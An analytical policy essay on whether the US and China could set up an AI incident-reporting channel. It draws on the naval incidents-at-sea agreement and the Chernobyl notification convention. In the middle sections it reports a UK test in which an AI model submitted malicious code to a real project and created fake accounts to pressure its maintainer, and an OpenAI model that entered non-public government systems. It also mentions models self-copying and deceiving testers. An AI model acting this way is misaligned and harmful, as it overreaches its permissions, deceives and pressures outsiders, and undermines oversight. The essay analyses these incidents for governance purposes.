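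Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next round of the AI dialogue was due that month, but there is no public record of a result.

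This history bears on whether countries can keep safety separate from their contest over technology. The United States was pressing partners to stay out of Chinese initiatives, and it tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected those curbs to strain the détente, yet the AI talks had not visibly broken down. So pressure on third countries did not stop the two leading powers from agreeing to warn each other. So far they have only promised to talk, which is much easier than making the first awkward report.

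### Why a government might stay silent

An incident report can reveal a model's capabilities. If a laboratory reports that its model broke out of a secure test environment, a rival learns roughly how good the model is at hacking. The rival may also learn which safeguards failed and exploit the same weakness before the developer fixes it.

Fear of blame can also discourage reporting. The suspension of Fable 5 in June, after Amazon researchers reported a weakness in its safeguards, probably made American companies less open. A foreign company would have more to fear, because Washington could treat its report as grounds for new export controls. Governments can also withhold a report because they don't yet know whether the incident was an accident, a crime or espionage.

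A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of being caught. Let *D* be the damage a government suffers when a rival learns of the incident, *H* the value of any help or goodwill it gets for reporting, and *C* the extra blame for a failed cover-up. If the rival would find out anyway with probability *p*, the government does better to report when

*D* − *H* < *p*(*D* + *C*).

With invented values of 5 for *D*, 1 for *H* and 5 for *C*, reporting is the better choice if *p* is above 40%. If the rival usually responds to reports with sanctions, so that *D* rises to 10, the threshold rises to 60%. For many accidents inside a data centre, *p* would be well below 40%. The rival can encourage reporting by promising not to punish honest reports, though such a promise is hard to keep if people have died.

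Forced alignment can also discourage third countries from reporting incidents. Suppose a ministry in a Pax Silica country finds that a Chinese model has corrupted its records. To report this to Washington, it has to admit using a Chinese model. If officials there might read the admission as "substantively engaging" with the rival, the ministry has a reason to repair the damage without reporting it. A country in both coalitions would have the same worry about reporting to Beijing.

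Technology controls have closed a channel for security warnings at least once. FIRST, an international forum through which security teams share information about cyberattacks, suspended Huawei's membership in September 2019 and attributed the decision to changes in US export rules. Its lawyers had to consider whether exchanging technical information with a blacklisted company might count as an export. Huawei's equipment runs in networks all over the world, so many of the people who lost contact with its security team were outside China. One suspension does not establish a pattern, but it shows that a warning channel can close without anyone intending to harm safety cooperation.

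### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

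One of the British government's own institutes was running the test, so the government did not depend on a company to report the incident. Anthropic also investigated and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* in October, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The public therefore got accounts from both the tester and the developer about three months after the event, which is a good result by the standards of most industries.

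The duties in the table had little to do with this disclosure. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of infrastructure. California's categories would probably not have covered the incident either, since nobody was hurt and the model's deception was aimed at an outsider, not at its developer's controls. The institute and the company already worked together, and both had reasons to be open. A less scrupulous institute and company could probably have kept quiet without breaking any of these rules.

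In a second, similar case, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June, according to EconoTimes. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The developer and the victim were again in allied countries, where disclosing the incident could be embarrassing but was unlikely to cause a security crisis.

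Now suppose a Chinese institute had been testing a Chinese model, and the software project was American. The maintainer would see malicious code arriving from fake accounts, with some technical traces leading to China. American investigators have seen many Chinese state hacking campaigns and would reasonably suspect another. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents like this one for intentional escalation.

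The Chinese institute could tell its own government and write to the maintainer. Even under the 2021 rule, it could describe any undisclosed flaw to the supplier of the affected product, but it could not give the same details to an American agency. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to use the new channel. Since no harm had occurred, they might conclude that the incident was too small to report, and the Americans would go on investigating what looked like an attack.

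Beijing could send an alert that identified the accounts, gave the time of the test, said that it had stopped and named someone who could answer questions, without having to explain how the model worked. American officials might suspect a cover story, but they could check whether the activity ended when Beijing said it did. Washington would have just as much to explain if an American model did the same to a Chinese project. Switching off a model's cyber safeguards is normal in a test of this kind, but a Chinese official who learned of it afterwards might see it as preparation for an attack.

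Christopher LaRoche makes the same point about the planned channel in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, as summarised by EconoTimes. The two countries share no criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no understanding of how to respond, so either could still misread a technical accident.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. Aircraft flew low over the other side's ships, and captains steered at each other to see who would turn first. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea near an American aircraft carrier. Either navy could have mistaken such an accident for the start of a battle.

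The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered shipping, and would report collisions and other incidents through naval attachés in the two capitals. Officers met every year to review the past year's complaints.

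American officers reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards. The meetings continued even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and, in 1983, shot down a Korean airliner. But the agreement could not prevent a collision that a government wanted. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow claimed the Americans had no right to be there.

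It helped that the agreement was modest and that neither navy had to reveal its plans, accept inspectors or give up any ships. Both had sailors at risk, and both had usually seen the incident they were arguing about. Because they met every year, the officers also knew each other before the next accident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need the same habit of talking about AI.

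The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, but Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022 to protest against the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have tended to cut off contact when relations are bad, which is when a warning channel is most useful. A low-level office that exchanges routine messages might be easier to keep open than a line between ministers. The American and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up under a 1987 agreement, worked this way. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) considers them as a model for AI, provided the two countries avoid the original centers' limitations.

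### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries. Two days later, workers' contaminated shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden. Swedish officials worked out that the source was abroad and asked Moscow, which announced the accident that evening.

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, and it took effect in October, six months after the Chernobyl explosion. A government must report any accident that sends, or may send, so much radioactive material across a border that it could affect another state's safety. It must immediately tell the states that may be affected the nature, time and location of the accident, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then send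 details of the cause, the weather and the radiation measurements as they become available. Each state also names a contact point. The United States, the Soviet Union and China had all joined by the end of 1988.

The convention does not define how much radiation would matter, so the government that had the accident makes the first judgement. It also has no penalty for failing to report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The measurements let neighbouring countries protect themselves and helped researchers trace the source to the southern Urals, but the Russian government denied that there had been an accident there, and no state ever reported one.

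The nuclear history suggests that Washington and Beijing could start reporting AI incidents to each other before they finish defining them. Nuclear experts introduced the international scale for rating accident severity only in 1990, four years after the convention. An AI channel could likewise open with a few obvious cases, and the harder classification work that Yuyuan Tantian wants could come later.

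### What AI lacks

Fallout made the 1986 Chernobyl accident hard for the Soviet government to conceal. It drifted over borders, other countries could measure it in standard units, and its mixture of elements pointed to a damaged reactor, so *p* in the calculation above was close to 1. By contrast, no instrument in another country will register an AI model copying itself to another server in the same company or deceiving its testers. The model may also be running in thousands of places, so there may be no single site to name in a report.

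AI incidents also differ in how much a rival can see. When a model attacks a foreign network, the victim has evidence from the start, as both navies did after a collision. The developer's government then gains little by staying silent, and may prevent a dangerous mistake by reporting the incident. A near miss inside a laboratory is more like a reactor accident without fallout, and neither precedent gives much reason to expect a rival to report it. Yet these near misses may be the most useful warnings, since they show what a model can do before it harms anyone outside the laboratory.

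Private ownership makes reporting harder still. Governments owned the navies and Chernobyl, but private companies hold most of the evidence about an AI accident, and they have customers and shareholders to consider before they call an official. The Chinese government has considerable power to get information out of its companies, while Washington has mostly asked for cooperation. The American official on duty at the line could therefore stay silent simply because nobody had told them about an accident.

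The two governments could begin by reporting cross-border attacks by AI systems that no official had ordered to act. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, also thinks they could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. They could test the hotline every week with a routine message, as operators of other hotlines do, and rehearse an invented incident once or twice a year. A duty to report laboratory near misses would have to come later, if at all, and each side would need a way to check the other's reports.
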